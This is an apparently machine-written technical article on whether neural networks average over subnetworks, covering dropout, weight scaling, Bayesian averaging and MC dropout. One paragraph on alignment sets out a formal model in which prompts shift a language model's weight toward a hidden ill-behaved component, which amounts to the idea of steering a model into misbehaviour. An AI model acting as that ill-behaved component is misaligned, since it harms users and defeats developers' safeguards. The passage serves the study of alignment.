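# Dropout, deep ensembles and lottery tickets: is a neural network an average of smaller networks?

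## What it would mean for a network to average over smaller networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets so that the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. Deleting some of the network's parts leaves a smaller network that still turns inputs into outputs, and a network of ordinary size contains an enormous number of these smaller ones. Since 2012, machine-learning researchers have repeatedly described a trained network as a collection of them. The description began with dropout, a training method that switches off a random set of units at every step. It returned in another form with the lottery ticket hypothesis, the claim that a large untrained network already contains small networks that would train well on their own. Some researchers mean that the large network's output is literally an average of the small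 networks' outputs, while others mean something looser, such as a competition among the small networks for influence. Whether the literal claim is true depends on which smaller networks are averaged and what kind of average is used.

### Networks, masks and subnetworks

In the notation $f(x; w)$, $x$ is the input, say the pixels of an image, and $w$ is the full list of weights. The computation runs in layers. Srivastava (2013), in *Improving Neural Networks with Dropout*, sets it out as two operations that repeat from one layer to the next:

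$$z^{(l+1)} = W^{(l+1)} y^{(l)} + b^{(l+1)}, \qquad y^{(l+1)} = \phi\left(z^{(l+1)}\right)$$

Here $y^{(l)}$ holds the outputs of the units in layer $l$, and $y^{(0)}$ is the input $x$. Each unit in the next layer multiplies those outputs by its own weights (a row of the matrix $W$), sums the results, adds a constant $b$, and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$ to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear function, $\max(0, z)$, which keeps positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In a classification network, a final softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

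Training usually starts from random weights and improves them by gradient descent. A loss function $L$ measures how badly the network does on the training examples. For a classifier it is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, summed over the examples. The gradient of the loss records, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly, and each step moves all the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

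$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla_w L(w)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses only a small random batch of examples. The rule contains no term for smaller networks, so we can only tell whether they play a part in the result by analyzing the weights or the path that training took.

A mask is a list of zeros and ones, one per unit, that picks out a smaller network. Applying it means multiplying each unit's output by its entry before passing it to the next layer. Units with a one work as before, while units with a zero contribute nothing, as if they had been removed along with their connections. What remains is a subnetwork, and a sub-model is a subnetwork treated as a predictor in its own right. Since each entry can take either value, $n$ units give $2^n$ masks. Three units give eight, counting the full network and the empty one. A computer can run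 through all 1,048,576 masks for twenty units, but not those for a thousand units, whose number has 302 digits.

*A Combinatorial Theory of Dropout* (2025) masks individual weights rather than whole units, so a network with $d$ weights has $2^d$ subnetworks. This gives far more masks than masking units does, because ten units that feed ten others have a hundred weights between them. Deleting a unit is the special case in which all of its connections are removed at once.

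Srivastava describes the $2^n$ "thinned" networks as sharing one set of weights, so they are not stored separately in memory. The number of weights grows at most as $n^2$. A connection between two hidden units (units that are neither inputs nor outputs) appears in every subnetwork that keeps both units, so adjusting its weight changes a quarter of all the subnetworks at once.

### Two ways to average predictions

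An ensemble is a set of models whose predictions someone combines into one. The best-known version in deep learning, the deep ensemble, consists of several networks trained separately from different random starts. To combine the members one needs a mixing weight $\pi_m$ for each member $m$, with the mixing weights summing to one, and a rule for averaging. (A mixing weight says how much a member counts, and has nothing to do with the weights inside a network.) The arithmetic mean is the plain weighted average of the members' probabilities:

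$$p_{\text{arith}}(y \mid x) = \sum_m \pi_m\, p_m(y \mid x)$$

This is what statisticians call a mixture. It describes the predictions of someone who picks a member at random, with chances $\pi_m$, and lets that member answer. The normalised geometric mean averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead, and then rescales:

$$p_{\text{geo}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \exp\left( \sum_m \pi_m \log p_m(y \mid x) \right)$$

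The factor $Z(x)$ makes the results sum to one over the possible answers. For $2^n$ equally weighted subnetworks, Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues write the same quantity as the $2^n$-th root of the product of the subnetworks' probabilities, again rescaled to sum to one (*An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, 2013).

The two rules can give similar or very different results. Suppose there are two possible answers and two members with equal mixing weights. If one member gives the first answer a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.5, the arithmetic mean is 0.70 and the normalised geometric mean is 0.75. If the probabilities are instead 0.8 and 0.001, the arithmetic mean is about 0.40 but the normalised geometric mean is about 0.06, because one probability near zero makes the whole product small. The arithmetic mean can't fall this far, because it is always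 at least each member's probability multiplied by that member's weight.

Both the geometric and the arithmetic mean can be justified for dropout. The training loss is a logarithm, and averaging a logarithm over many masks gives the logarithm of a geometric mean. Melis, Blundell and colleagues (2018), in *Pushing the bounds of dropout*, observe that people who think of dropout as an ensemble typically use the geometric mean for this reason, while those who think of it in Bayesian terms use the arithmetic mean. *Understanding Dropout*, a mathematical analysis from 2013, connects the two by treating normalised weighted geometric means as approximations to expectations, which are arithmetic means.

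The mixing weights need not be equal either. If each unit is kept independently with probability $p$, a mask that keeps $k$ of $n$ units has a mixing weight of $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. At $p = 0.5$, all masks have equal weight. With three units and $p = 0.8$, the full network has a weight of 0.512 and the empty one 0.008.

### The Bayesian model average

In a Bayesian model average the mixing weights come from the data. Let $h$ stand for a hypothesis, meaning a model that assigns probabilities to outcomes, and let $D$ be the data seen so far. The prediction for a new case is

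$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_h p(y \mid x, h)\, p(h \mid D), \qquad p(h \mid D) \propto p(h)\, p(D \mid h)$$

Bayesian averaging weights each hypothesis's prediction by its posterior probability $p(h \mid D)$, which is proportional to its prior probability $p(h)$ times its likelihood $p(D \mid h)$, the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis. Suppose two hypotheses have equal prior probabilities, and every observed label has a probability of 0.8 under one and 0.7 under the other. The odds in favor of the better hypothesis are about 4 to 1 after ten examples and about 630,000 to 1 after a hundred, by which point the average is practically the same as the better hypothesis's prediction.

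That behaviour follows from the meaning of the mixing weights. Raftery, Painter and Volinsky (2005), in *BMA*, define a model's weight as the posterior probability that it is correct, given that one of the models considered is correct. The average reflects uncertainty about which model is correct, and this uncertainty shrinks as data come in. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, calls the procedure "soft model selection" to distinguish it from methods that combine models because the combination is better than any one of them.

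For a neural network, each setting of the weights $w$ is a hypothesis, and since weights vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral, $\int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, describe ordinary training as a crude approximation to this integral, which puts all the posterior probability on a single setting $\hat{w}$. In this description, a trained network is one hypothesis, and the average is taken over many networks. The claim that a single network already contains a Bayesian average is different and needs separate evidence.

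### Four tests

A literal claim that a network averages over its sub-models can be broken into four parts, each of which could fail while the others hold:

- The output test: the full network's output equals a weighted mean of its sub-models' outputs.
- The competence test: each sub-model predicts well when it runs alone.
- The difference test: the sub-models compute different functions.
- The evidence test, for Bayesian claims only: the mixing weights follow prior times likelihood.

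Some methods pass the output test by construction, because they compute several outputs and average them. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, distinguish two kinds of these methods: those with explicit members, such as deep ensembles, and those that draw samples from an approximate posterior, among which they count leaving dropout on at prediction time. An ordinary run of a full network computes only one output, and the claim is that this output is approximately what averaging would have given. *A Combinatorial Theory of Dropout* writes this as $f_\theta(x) \approx \mathbb{E}_M[f_{\theta \odot M}(x)]$, where $\theta$ is the list of weights, $M$ is a random mask on them and $\mathbb{E}_M$ is the mean over masks.

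The formula is nearly right for the linear model in that paper's derivation. The mean over masks is $p$ times the full output, so multiplying the weights by $p$ makes the two sides equal. This equality breaks down for nonlinear units. Suppose a unit has two inputs, both equal to 1, with weights $+1$ and $-1$. The four masks on those inputs give totals of 0, 1, −1 and 0, with a mean of 0, which equals the full total. The rectified linear function turns these totals into 0, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25, but the full unit still gives 0, and no rescaling of its weights will change that. In a real network the discrepancy could be large or negligible, and determining which requires a measurement or a bound.

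The output test is also too easy to pass if we can choose the sub-models afterwards, because any probability distribution can be written as a mixture of two others in infinitely many ways. A claim about subnetworks is informative only because the masks fix in advance which sub-models are averaged.

The number of possible masks gives some reason to doubt that most subnetworks are competent. If a network of a thousand units trains on a billion examples, with a fresh mask each time, it uses at most a billion of some $10^{301}$ subnetworks. Warde-Farley and colleagues remark that the vast majority never receive a gradient step. If those subnetworks predict well, they do so because of weights trained under other masks. If most of them do no better than chance, the average could still be defined mathematically, but it would be odd to call its terms models.

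The difference test compares functions rather than weights, because models with different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units in the same layer, together with all their connections, changes the list of weights but leaves every output the same. Wilson and Izmailov point out that two settings of the weights that give similar functions are largely redundant in a model average. Srivastava likewise notes that averaging helps most when the individual models differ. If all the sub-models compute the same function, the network passes the output test trivially, and describing it as many models adds nothing to describing it as one.

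Good predictions don't show that an average is Bayesian. Minka illustrates this with three overlapping circles on a plane, where a point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of them. Each circle is treated as a hypothesis about the class. An equal vote among the three is always right. The Bayesian average starts near that vote but gets worse with more data, because its weight shifts to whichever circle fits slightly better. Even a difference in error rate of 19.99% against 20% eventually gives one hypothesis all the weight. So a network whose sub-models kept fixed weights could be an excellent ensemble and still fail the evidence test.

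### Why the answer matters

The question matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. If a network is a mixture, one of its components could have a different goal from the rest and go unnoticed while its share is small. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) formalises this by writing a language model's distribution over text as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component. The model's average behaviour is then the weighted average of the two, and a prompt changes the weights. If the ill-behaved component has a weight of 10% and a prompt is a hundred times likelier under it than under the other, its weight rises to about 92%. Any model's output distribution can be decomposed this way on paper, so the decomposition does not imply that some set of units computes the ill-behaved part. If a mask did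 pick out such a set, researchers could look for it, test it alone and perhaps delete it. A network that is a single function may still behave badly on some inputs, but the cause would lie in the function as a whole rather than in a separate component.

Researchers have taken four main positions on what a trained network is. The first, introduced with dropout, is that the network approximates an average over exponentially many subnetworks with shared weights. The second is a Bayesian reading of dropout, in which the random masks produce samples from an approximate posterior over weights. The third, which extends the lottery ticket hypothesis to ordinary training, is that gradient descent finds and strengthens a promising subnetwork already present at the start. The fourth is that a trained network is one function, whose parts work only together and make no predictions of their own.

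## The view that a dropout network averages its subnetworks

The averaging view is as old as dropout. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) at the University of Toronto proposed dropout as a remedy for overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples much better than it predicts new ones. They called it "a very efficient way of performing model averaging with neural networks". In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) stated the aim more exactly, as approximating an equally weighted geometric mean of the predictions of exponentially many models that share their weights. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still introduces dropout as an attempt to mimic an ensemble average without the computation an ensemble requires, though it adds that sharing the weights makes dropout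 different from a real ensemble average.

### How dropout trains and predicts

Dropout draws a new mask for every training example. Each unit stays in with keep probability $p$, independently of the others, so the usual layer computation gains one step:

$$r_j^{(l)} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p), \qquad \tilde{y}^{(l)} = r^{(l)} \odot y^{(l)}, \qquad z^{(l+1)} = W^{(l+1)} \tilde{y}^{(l)} + b^{(l+1)}$$

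The vector $r^{(l)}$ is the mask for layer $l$, whose entries are one with probability $p$ and zero otherwise, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The gradient of the loss runs back through the same thinned network that made the prediction, so weights attached to a dropped unit get a gradient of zero from that example. Averaging the gradients over a batch gives a single update to the shared weights. Srivastava and colleagues typically kept hidden units with probability 0.5 and inputs with probability 0.8.

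Dropout's subnetworks share weights, so training one can change the output of another. Suppose a logistic unit has two inputs, both equal to 1, with weights 2 and −1, and the right answer is 1. The unit turns its total input $z$, the logit, into a probability $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the mask keeps only the first input, the logit is 2 and the right answer gets a probability of 0.881. The gradient for the first weight is 0.881 − 1 = −0.119, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves that weight from 2 to about 2.012, while the second weight stays at −1. The subnetwork with both inputs also uses the first weight, so its logit rises from 1 to about 1.012, even though this step didn't run it.

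For prediction, the full network runs once without a mask. Every unit's outgoing weights are multiplied by $p$, so that each unit contributes to the next layer what it contributed on average during training. With $p = 0.5$ this halves the weights, and Hinton and colleagues call the result the "mean network". An equivalent version multiplies the outputs of kept units by $1/p$ during training and leaves the weights unchanged for prediction.

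Training therefore almost never runs the full network that makes the predictions. Srivastava and colleagues say this is one reason dropout networks take two to three times as long to train, because each gradient is computed for a different random architecture rather than the final one. Proponents of the averaging view have to explain why the full network works so well even though it was not itself trained.

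### Bagging and co-adaptation

Part of the explanation comes from bagging, an older statistical method that trains each member of an ensemble on its own random sample of the training examples and then gives their predictions equal weight. Hinton and colleagues describe dropout as an extreme form of bagging, in which each model trains on a single example and shared weights tie it strongly to all the others. Dropout would not work without this sharing, because most of the subnetworks are never trained directly.

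Dropout also differs from Bayesian averaging because it weights all subnetworks equally, regardless of how well each fits the data, so it fails the evidence test by design. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge this, calling Bayesian weighting "the more correct approach" and offering dropout as an alternative that needs less computation. They compared the two on a small genetics dataset, where the task was to predict how cells splice RNA. A Bayesian neural network scored 623 bits on the quality measure (higher is better), a dropout network 567, and an ordinary network with early stopping 440.

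Hinton and colleagues also wanted to prevent co-adaptation, in which units are useful only alongside particular others, for example when one unit corrects another's mistakes. Co-adapted units can fit the training examples and then fail on new ones. Under dropout any other unit may be missing, so gradient descent favours features that help in many contexts. Srivastava and colleagues draw an analogy with conspiracies, saying that ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one plot in which fifty people must all play their parts.

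They looked for the effect in two autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, each with 256 hidden units. Both reconstructed handwritten digits about equally well. Single units in the autoencoder trained without dropout did not appear to detect anything meaningful, while those in the one trained with dropout seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots.

This is more relevant to the competence test than to the output test. If most units help in most random contexts, most random subnetworks should predict reasonably well. But a single function built from robust, partly redundant parts would have the same kind of features, whether or not its output equals an average.

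The early benchmark results leave the same ambiguity. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, the best published result for a standard network without extra tricks was 160 errors on 10,000 test images. Hinton and colleagues reduced this to about 130 with dropout on the hidden units and a cap on the size of each unit's incoming weights, and to about 110 by also dropping a fifth of the pixels. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, dropout in one layer cut a single network's error from 48.6% to 42.4%. The winner of the 2010 competition on that data had averaged six models and had an error of 47.2%.

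A single network beating an average of six is weak evidence for the ensemble reading, because the six were older and weaker models. In the 2012 competition, one dropout network's five best guesses missed the right label on 18.2% of validation images. Averaging five such networks lowered this to 16.4%, so dropout alone had not provided the full benefit of an ensemble.

### Why weight scaling gives a geometric mean

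For one kind of network, weight scaling is more than a convenient shortcut. Suppose the mask applies only to the last hidden layer, just before the softmax. For a given input, the outputs $h_j$ of that layer do not depend on the mask. A mask $m$ gives answer $k$ the logit and the log-probability

$$z_k(m) = b_k + \sum_j m_j W_{kj} h_j, \qquad \log p_k(m) = z_k(m) - \log \sum_i e^{z_i(m)}$$

The normalised geometric mean averages these log-probabilities over all masks and then rescales. The last term differs from mask to mask, but for any given mask it is the same for every answer $k$. Its average is therefore a constant, which the rescaling cancels. Only the average logits remain, and since the average of $m_j$ is $p$,

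$$p_{\text{geo}}(k) = \frac{\exp\left(b_k + \sum_j p\, W_{kj} h_j\right)}{\sum_i \exp\left(b_i + \sum_j p\, W_{ij} h_j\right)}$$

The full network computes exactly this once its last weights are multiplied by $p$. One run replaces a calculation over $2^N$ subnetworks, where $N$ is the number of units in the layer.

For a logistic unit, the odds $\sigma(z)/(1-\sigma(z))$ equal $e^z$, so the geometric mean of several such odds is $e$ raised to the mean logit, which is the odds at the mean logit. Baldi and Sadowski (2014) prove in *The Dropout Learning Algorithm* that logistic functions and constants are the only functions with values between 0 and 1 for which the geometric mean of the odds equals the odds at the mean input for every set of inputs.

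The logistic unit with weights 2 and −1 has four subnetworks, which count equally when the keep probability is 1/2:

| Inputs kept | Logit | Probability of answer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.500 |
| First only | 2 | 0.881 |
| Second only | −1 | 0.269 |
| Both | 1 | 0.731 |

Weight scaling halves the weights to 1 and −0.5, which gives a logit of 0.5 and a probability of 0.622. The normalized geometric mean of the four subnetworks' probabilities is the same. The geometric mean of the probabilities is 0.542, that of their complements is 0.329, and 0.542/(0.542 + 0.329) = 0.622. The arithmetic mean of the four probabilities, however, is 0.595.

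Weight scaling is therefore not a mixture. Picking one of the four subnetworks at random and sampling an answer from it would give 1 in 59.5% of cases, compared with 62.2% under weight scaling. The gap is small here only because the logits are small. With weights of 20 and −10, the four probabilities are almost exactly 0.5, 1, 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.625, but weight scaling gives 0.993, because a very confident subnetwork can outweigh several uncertain ones in an average of logits, but not in a mixture.

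Hinton and colleagues add a guarantee: unless the subnetworks all agree, the mean network gives the correct answer a higher log-probability than the subnetworks do on average. It follows from the formula for the geometric mean,

$$\log p_{\text{geo}}(y) = \sum_m \pi_m \log p_m(y) - \log Z$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the geometric means before rescaling. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, and the arithmetic means sum to one, so $Z$ is at most one and $-\log Z$ is at least zero. In the example $Z$ is 0.871 and the gain is 0.138, whichever answer is right. The gain is zero if all subnetworks agree.

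The guarantee is only relative to the average subnetwork. A mixture has the same kind of guarantee, and in the example it does better than weight scaling when the correct answer is 0 (0.405 against 0.378). The guarantee also depends on the loss. Baldi and Sadowski claim it holds for every convex error function, but their proof assumes that a convex function of an increasing function is always convex, which is false. The claim fails for squared error. If two sub-models give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.999 when the truth is 0, their squared errors average 0.62, but the normalised geometric mean, 0.969, has a squared error of 0.94.

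For the logarithmic loss, the formula explains a good deal about dropout training. Each step lowers the loss of one randomly chosen sub-model, so over many steps dropout minimises the sub-models' average loss, which does not reward them for disagreeing. The strongest argument for the view is that dropout trains sub-models to predict on their own, and weight scaling then combines them into a full network whose loss, in the one-layer case, is no higher than that average.

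### Extending the argument to deep networks

Most networks have several hidden layers with masks on all of them. Baldi and Sadowski worked out in *Understanding Dropout* how far the result survives. In a linear network, one without nonlinear functions between the layers, it survives completely. If $S_i$ is the activity of a unit and the sum runs over the units $j$ that feed it, then

$$\mathbb{E}[S_i] = \sum_j w_{ij}\, p_j\, \mathbb{E}[S_j]$$

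The activity of unit $j$ depends only on masks in earlier layers, so it is independent of the unit's own mask entry, and the mean of their product is the product of their means. In a linear network, applying the rule layer by layer therefore gives the exact arithmetic mean over all subnetworks at any depth. However, a linear network can compute only linear functions.

For layers of logistic units, where $O_i = \sigma(S_i)$ is a unit's output and NGM stands for the normalised geometric mean over subnetworks, the argument needs three steps:

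$$\mathbb{E}[O_i] \approx \text{NGM}(O_i), \qquad \text{NGM}(O_i) = \sigma(\mathbb{E}[S_i]), \qquad \mathbb{E}[S_i] = \sum_j w_{ij}\, p_j\, \mathbb{E}[O_j]$$

The second equation is the logistic identity and the third is the linear rule, and both are exact. The approximation comes in because the next layer needs each unit's arithmetic mean, while weight scaling supplies a geometric one. The two agree when every subnetwork gives the unit the same output, and also when the outputs balance evenly around one half. Otherwise, if $E$ is the mean of the unit's output and $V$ its variance across subnetworks, Baldi and Sadowski estimate the difference as

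$$E - \text{NGM} \approx \frac{V(1-2E)}{1-2V}$$

From this, Baldi and Sadowski conclude that the error is always small. But the formula omits higher-order terms, which can dominate. For the unit with weights 2 and −1, it predicts a difference of −0.012, while the true difference is −0.027. For weights of 20 and −10, it predicts −0.07, while the true difference is −0.37. So the argument holds when subnetworks disagree mildly, but it gives no general bound on the error. How well weight scaling works in a deep network therefore has to be tested empirically. In their simulation of a digit classifier with four hidden layers, the errors grew only slowly from layer to layer.

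For rectified linear units, which replace negative totals with zero, weight scaling is exact when a unit's total has the same sign under every mask. When the totals are centered near zero, the error is proportional to their spread. If they follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the unit's average output is about $0.4s$, while weight scaling gives zero. Baldi and Sadowski expect the spread to be small in practice because dropout penalizes it.

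That defence also weakens the ensemble reading. If the hidden units behave almost identically under every mask, the averaging is accurate, but the sub-models differ less from one another. A network that does better on the output test therefore tends to do worse on the difference test, except in the last layer, where the identity is exact however much the sub-models disagree.

### A combinatorial version

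*A Combinatorial Theory of Dropout*, by Sahil Dhayalkar, is a more recent attempt to justify the view by counting good subnetworks. It places every mask at a corner of a high-dimensional cube, where neighbouring corners differ in one entry, and treats dropout training as a random walk over the corners. However, successive masks are drawn independently, so at $p = 0.8$ they differ in about a third of their entries rather than one. A subnetwork counts as generalising if its test loss minus its training loss is below a small threshold, such as 0.02. Dhayalkar argues that such subnetworks make up a fixed share of all possible subnetworks and form connected clusters. In his experiments, all 1,000 subnetworks sampled from each trained network met the criterion.

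A subnetwork can generalise in Dhayalkar's sense and still predict worse than a uniform guess, because the score does not measure how well it predicts. A subnetwork that guesses at random does equally badly on training and test data, so its score is close to zero and it qualifies. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the subnetworks sampled from one network had an average test loss of 3.11, worse than the 2.30 from giving every class a probability of one tenth. On the MNIST digits, the sampled subnetworks did far better, with losses of 0.52 and 0.55.

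His theorem that the trained network approximates the average of its subnetworks is a heuristic argument, and he tested it on networks from which he had removed the nonlinear functions. The full network and the average chose the same label for 95% to 99.95% of inputs. Their probabilities differed much more, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ, zero if they are identical) of 0.5 to 2.6. This is probably because he did not scale the full network's weights. In a linear network, masking the weights shrinks the average logits by roughly a factor of $p$ per layer. This preserves the top label but changes the probabilities, so agreement on labels is weak evidence that the distributions agree.

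### Dropout in language models

All of these arguments concern networks trained with dropout, and most large language models are not trained with it. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trace the decline in its use in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*. The original method dropped half the units. BERT, GPT-2 and T5, language models from 2018 to 2020, dropped a tenth, and the reports on more recent open models such as LLaMA don't mention dropout. The usual explanation is that pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, goes through the data only about once, so there is little overfitting to prevent.

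Liu and colleagues tested whether language models do better without dropout. They pretrained BERT and two models from the open Pythia family, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, at drop rates from 0 to 0.3. The versions without dropout had a lower loss on held-out text, did better on tests of grammar and question answering, and did marginally better on a test of logical inference. Using dropout only for the first 35% of training was worse than not using it at all. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that a small LSTM, an older type of network, also did better without dropout, with a best validation loss of 5.9 compared with 6.5 with dropout.

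Liu and colleagues also tried to overwrite facts stored in the BERT models, and one of two editing methods succeeded more often on models trained without dropout. They suggest that dropout leads a network to store several independent copies of a fact. This redundancy would help subnetworks predict on their own, but it would also make them more alike.

Dropout is still used, and it may become common again as developers run short of new text. Liu and colleagues used it for fine-tuning, the shorter later stage of training, because there they passed over the data several times. Repeating data brings back overfitting. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model for 100 passes over the same text, and its loss on held-out text was lowest after 16 passes and then rose steadily.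 *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reports that when data is repeated, dropping 10% or 30% of units in a model's feedforward layers clearly helps, while 50% is too much. But in *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (2023), models trained with a suitable drop rate for 256 passes over about 134 million tokens (pieces of words) still performed well below models trained on new text without dropout.

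Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, used a different remedy for overfitting, a much stronger penalty on large weights. They then trained several language models separately and averaged their logits. This gives the normalised geometric mean of the models' predictions, which dropout is supposed to approximate for its subnetworks, but these models share no weights. Three models of 300 million parameters each, combined in this way, had a lower loss than the 3.43 that Kim and colleagues project for a single model of unlimited size. The result shows that the geometric mean is a good way to combine language models, but it doesn't show whether a single model contains subnetworks worth combining.

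The algebra of the last layer also holds for a network trained without dropout, but it proves very little. If we randomly mask the last hidden layer of any network that ends in a softmax and multiply the outputs of the kept units by $1/p$, the average logits equal the full network's logits. The full network's output is therefore exactly the normalised geometric mean of the subnetworks' outputs. This is true for every choice of weights, including the random ones before training starts. Dropout also trains the subnetworks to predict well by themselves, which the algebra doesn't guarantee. Hinton and colleagues say that ordinary training does the opposite and produces units that work only in combination. If they are right, the subnetworks of a language model pretrained without dropout should be poor predictors, and calling such a model an ensemble would require evidence from outside the theory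 of dropout.

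## The view that dropout samples from a Bayesian posterior

Weight scaling gives a single prediction and does not show how much the subnetworks' predictions vary. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on at prediction time, running the network many times with fresh masks, and using the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. They called this MC dropout, short for Monte Carlo dropout. Srivastava and colleagues had presented dropout as an alternative to Bayesian averaging that requires less computation, but Gal and Ghahramani argue that dropout training already approximates Bayesian averaging, with each random mask giving a sample from an approximate posterior over the network's weights.

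The spread is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, the kind that better training data could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the outcome. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) illustrates the difference with handwritten digits. A scrawl that could be a 1 or a 4 has aleatoric uncertainty, because even a perfect model couldn't determine which one the writer meant. The Roman numeral IV is unambiguous, but a model trained without Roman numerals has epistemic uncertainty about it.

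### From random masks to an approximate posterior

The exact posterior $p(w \mid D)$ is far too complicated to compute for a neural network. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution $q(w)$, taken from a family chosen in advance and adjusted to be as close to the posterior as possible. Gal and Ghahramani build their family from dropout masks. For layer $i$,

$$W_i = M_i\, \text{diag}(z_i), \qquad z_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p_i)$$

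Here $M_i$ is the weight matrix that training adjusts, and $z_i$ is a mask on the layer's input units. A zero in the mask sets a whole column of weights to zero, which has the same effect as dropping the corresponding unit. Each draw of the masks therefore produces one setting of all the network's weights, which in Bayesian terms is one hypothesis.

Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$ to the posterior. We can't compute the posterior, but Bayes' rule lets us rewrite the divergence in terms that don't contain it:

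$$\text{KL}\big(q(w) \,\|\, p(w \mid D)\big) = \log p(D) - \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid w)] + \text{KL}\big(q(w) \,\|\, p(w)\big)$$

Since $\log p(D)$ does not depend on $q$, training only has to minimise the other two terms:

$$\mathcal{F}(M) = -\sum_n \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(y_n \mid x_n, w)] + \text{KL}\big(q(w) \,\|\, p(w)\big)$$

The sum over examples is the subnetworks' average loss, which dropout training already minimises by drawing one random mask per example. So far, the only approximation is the choice of family.

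The remaining term penalises $q$ for departing from the prior $p(w)$. Gal and Ghahramani use a normal prior with mean zero and variance $1/l^2$ for each weight. Roughly speaking, a column of weights $m$ costs $l^2\|m\|^2/2$ when the mask keeps it, and its size doesn't matter when the mask drops it, so the average cost is $p\, l^2 \|m\|^2/2$. That has the form of weight decay, a penalty on large squared weights that practitioners often add to the loss anyway. For a regression problem with $N$ examples and noise of variance $1/\tau$, the two penalties match when the weight-decay coefficient is

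$$\lambda = \frac{p\, l^2}{2N\tau}$$

Training a network with dropout and weight decay therefore minimises an approximation to $\mathcal{F}$, for some prior and some noise level. Much of the method's appeal is that it requires no change to training. Weiss and Tonella describe it as the fastest way to approximate a Bayesian network, though prediction takes many passes instead of one.

Gal and Ghahramani state their main result for a deep Gaussian process rather than a neural network. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A deep Gaussian process feeds the output of one Gaussian process into another. In their appendix, they add that the procedure is also a form of variational inference in a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights.

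### Mean and variance from repeated passes

To predict for a new input, we run the network $T$ times with independent masks and get outputs $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_T$. The predictive mean and variance are

$$\bar{y} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat{y}_t, \qquad \text{Var}(y) \approx \frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\hat{y}_t - \bar{y}\right)^2$$

Suppose five passes give 1.8, 2.1, 2.0, 2.3 and 1.8, and the noise has a variance of 0.1. The passes have a mean of 2.0 and a variance of 0.036, which is the epistemic part. Adding the noise variance, which is the aleatoric part, gives a total variance of 0.136.

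For a classifier, MC dropout takes the arithmetic mean of the sampled subnetworks' softmax probabilities, rather than the geometric mean of weight scaling. Gal and Ghahramani found that MC dropout also gave more accurate regression predictions than weight scaling.

In one demonstration, they took an MNIST classifier with dropout before its last layer, rotated an image of a 1 in steps, and ran each of the twelve resulting images through the network 100 times. The network labelled the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For an image in the middle of the sequence, the probabilities could vary across the whole range from 0 to 1 between runs. A system that monitored this spread could pass such an image to a person.

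They also tested the method on ten regression datasets against two other approximate Bayesian methods. MC dropout had the best log-likelihood on held-out data every time, though the masks explain only part of its score. The networks had 50 hidden units, and the drop rates were 5% or 0.5%. On Boston house prices, the log-likelihood was −2.46 with dropout and −2.59 without it, so without the masks the method would have narrowly lost to the better of its two rivals, which scored −2.57. However, log-likelihood rewards accurate mean predictions as well as good uncertainty estimates, so these results can't show how close the mask distribution is to the posterior.

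### Why the spread does not shrink with more data

A posterior normally narrows as data come in, but Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer prove in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that the dropout distribution doesn't change if every training example is duplicated. Duplication leaves the average loss the same function of the weights. If the weight penalty and the keep probability also stay the same, so do the best solution and the spread across masks. An agent that relies on this spread therefore can't distinguish an observation made once from one made a thousand times. Osband and colleagues concede that the case is somewhat contrived, but an example with a single weight shows the same failure on ordinary data.

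Take a network with one weight $w$ and a constant input of 1. The targets have a mean of 2 and noise of variance 1. The keep probability is 1/2, there is no weight decay, and the network doubles the weight whenever the mask keeps it. Each pass then outputs either $2w$ or 0, and the average squared error for a target $y$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(y - 2w)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}y^2$$

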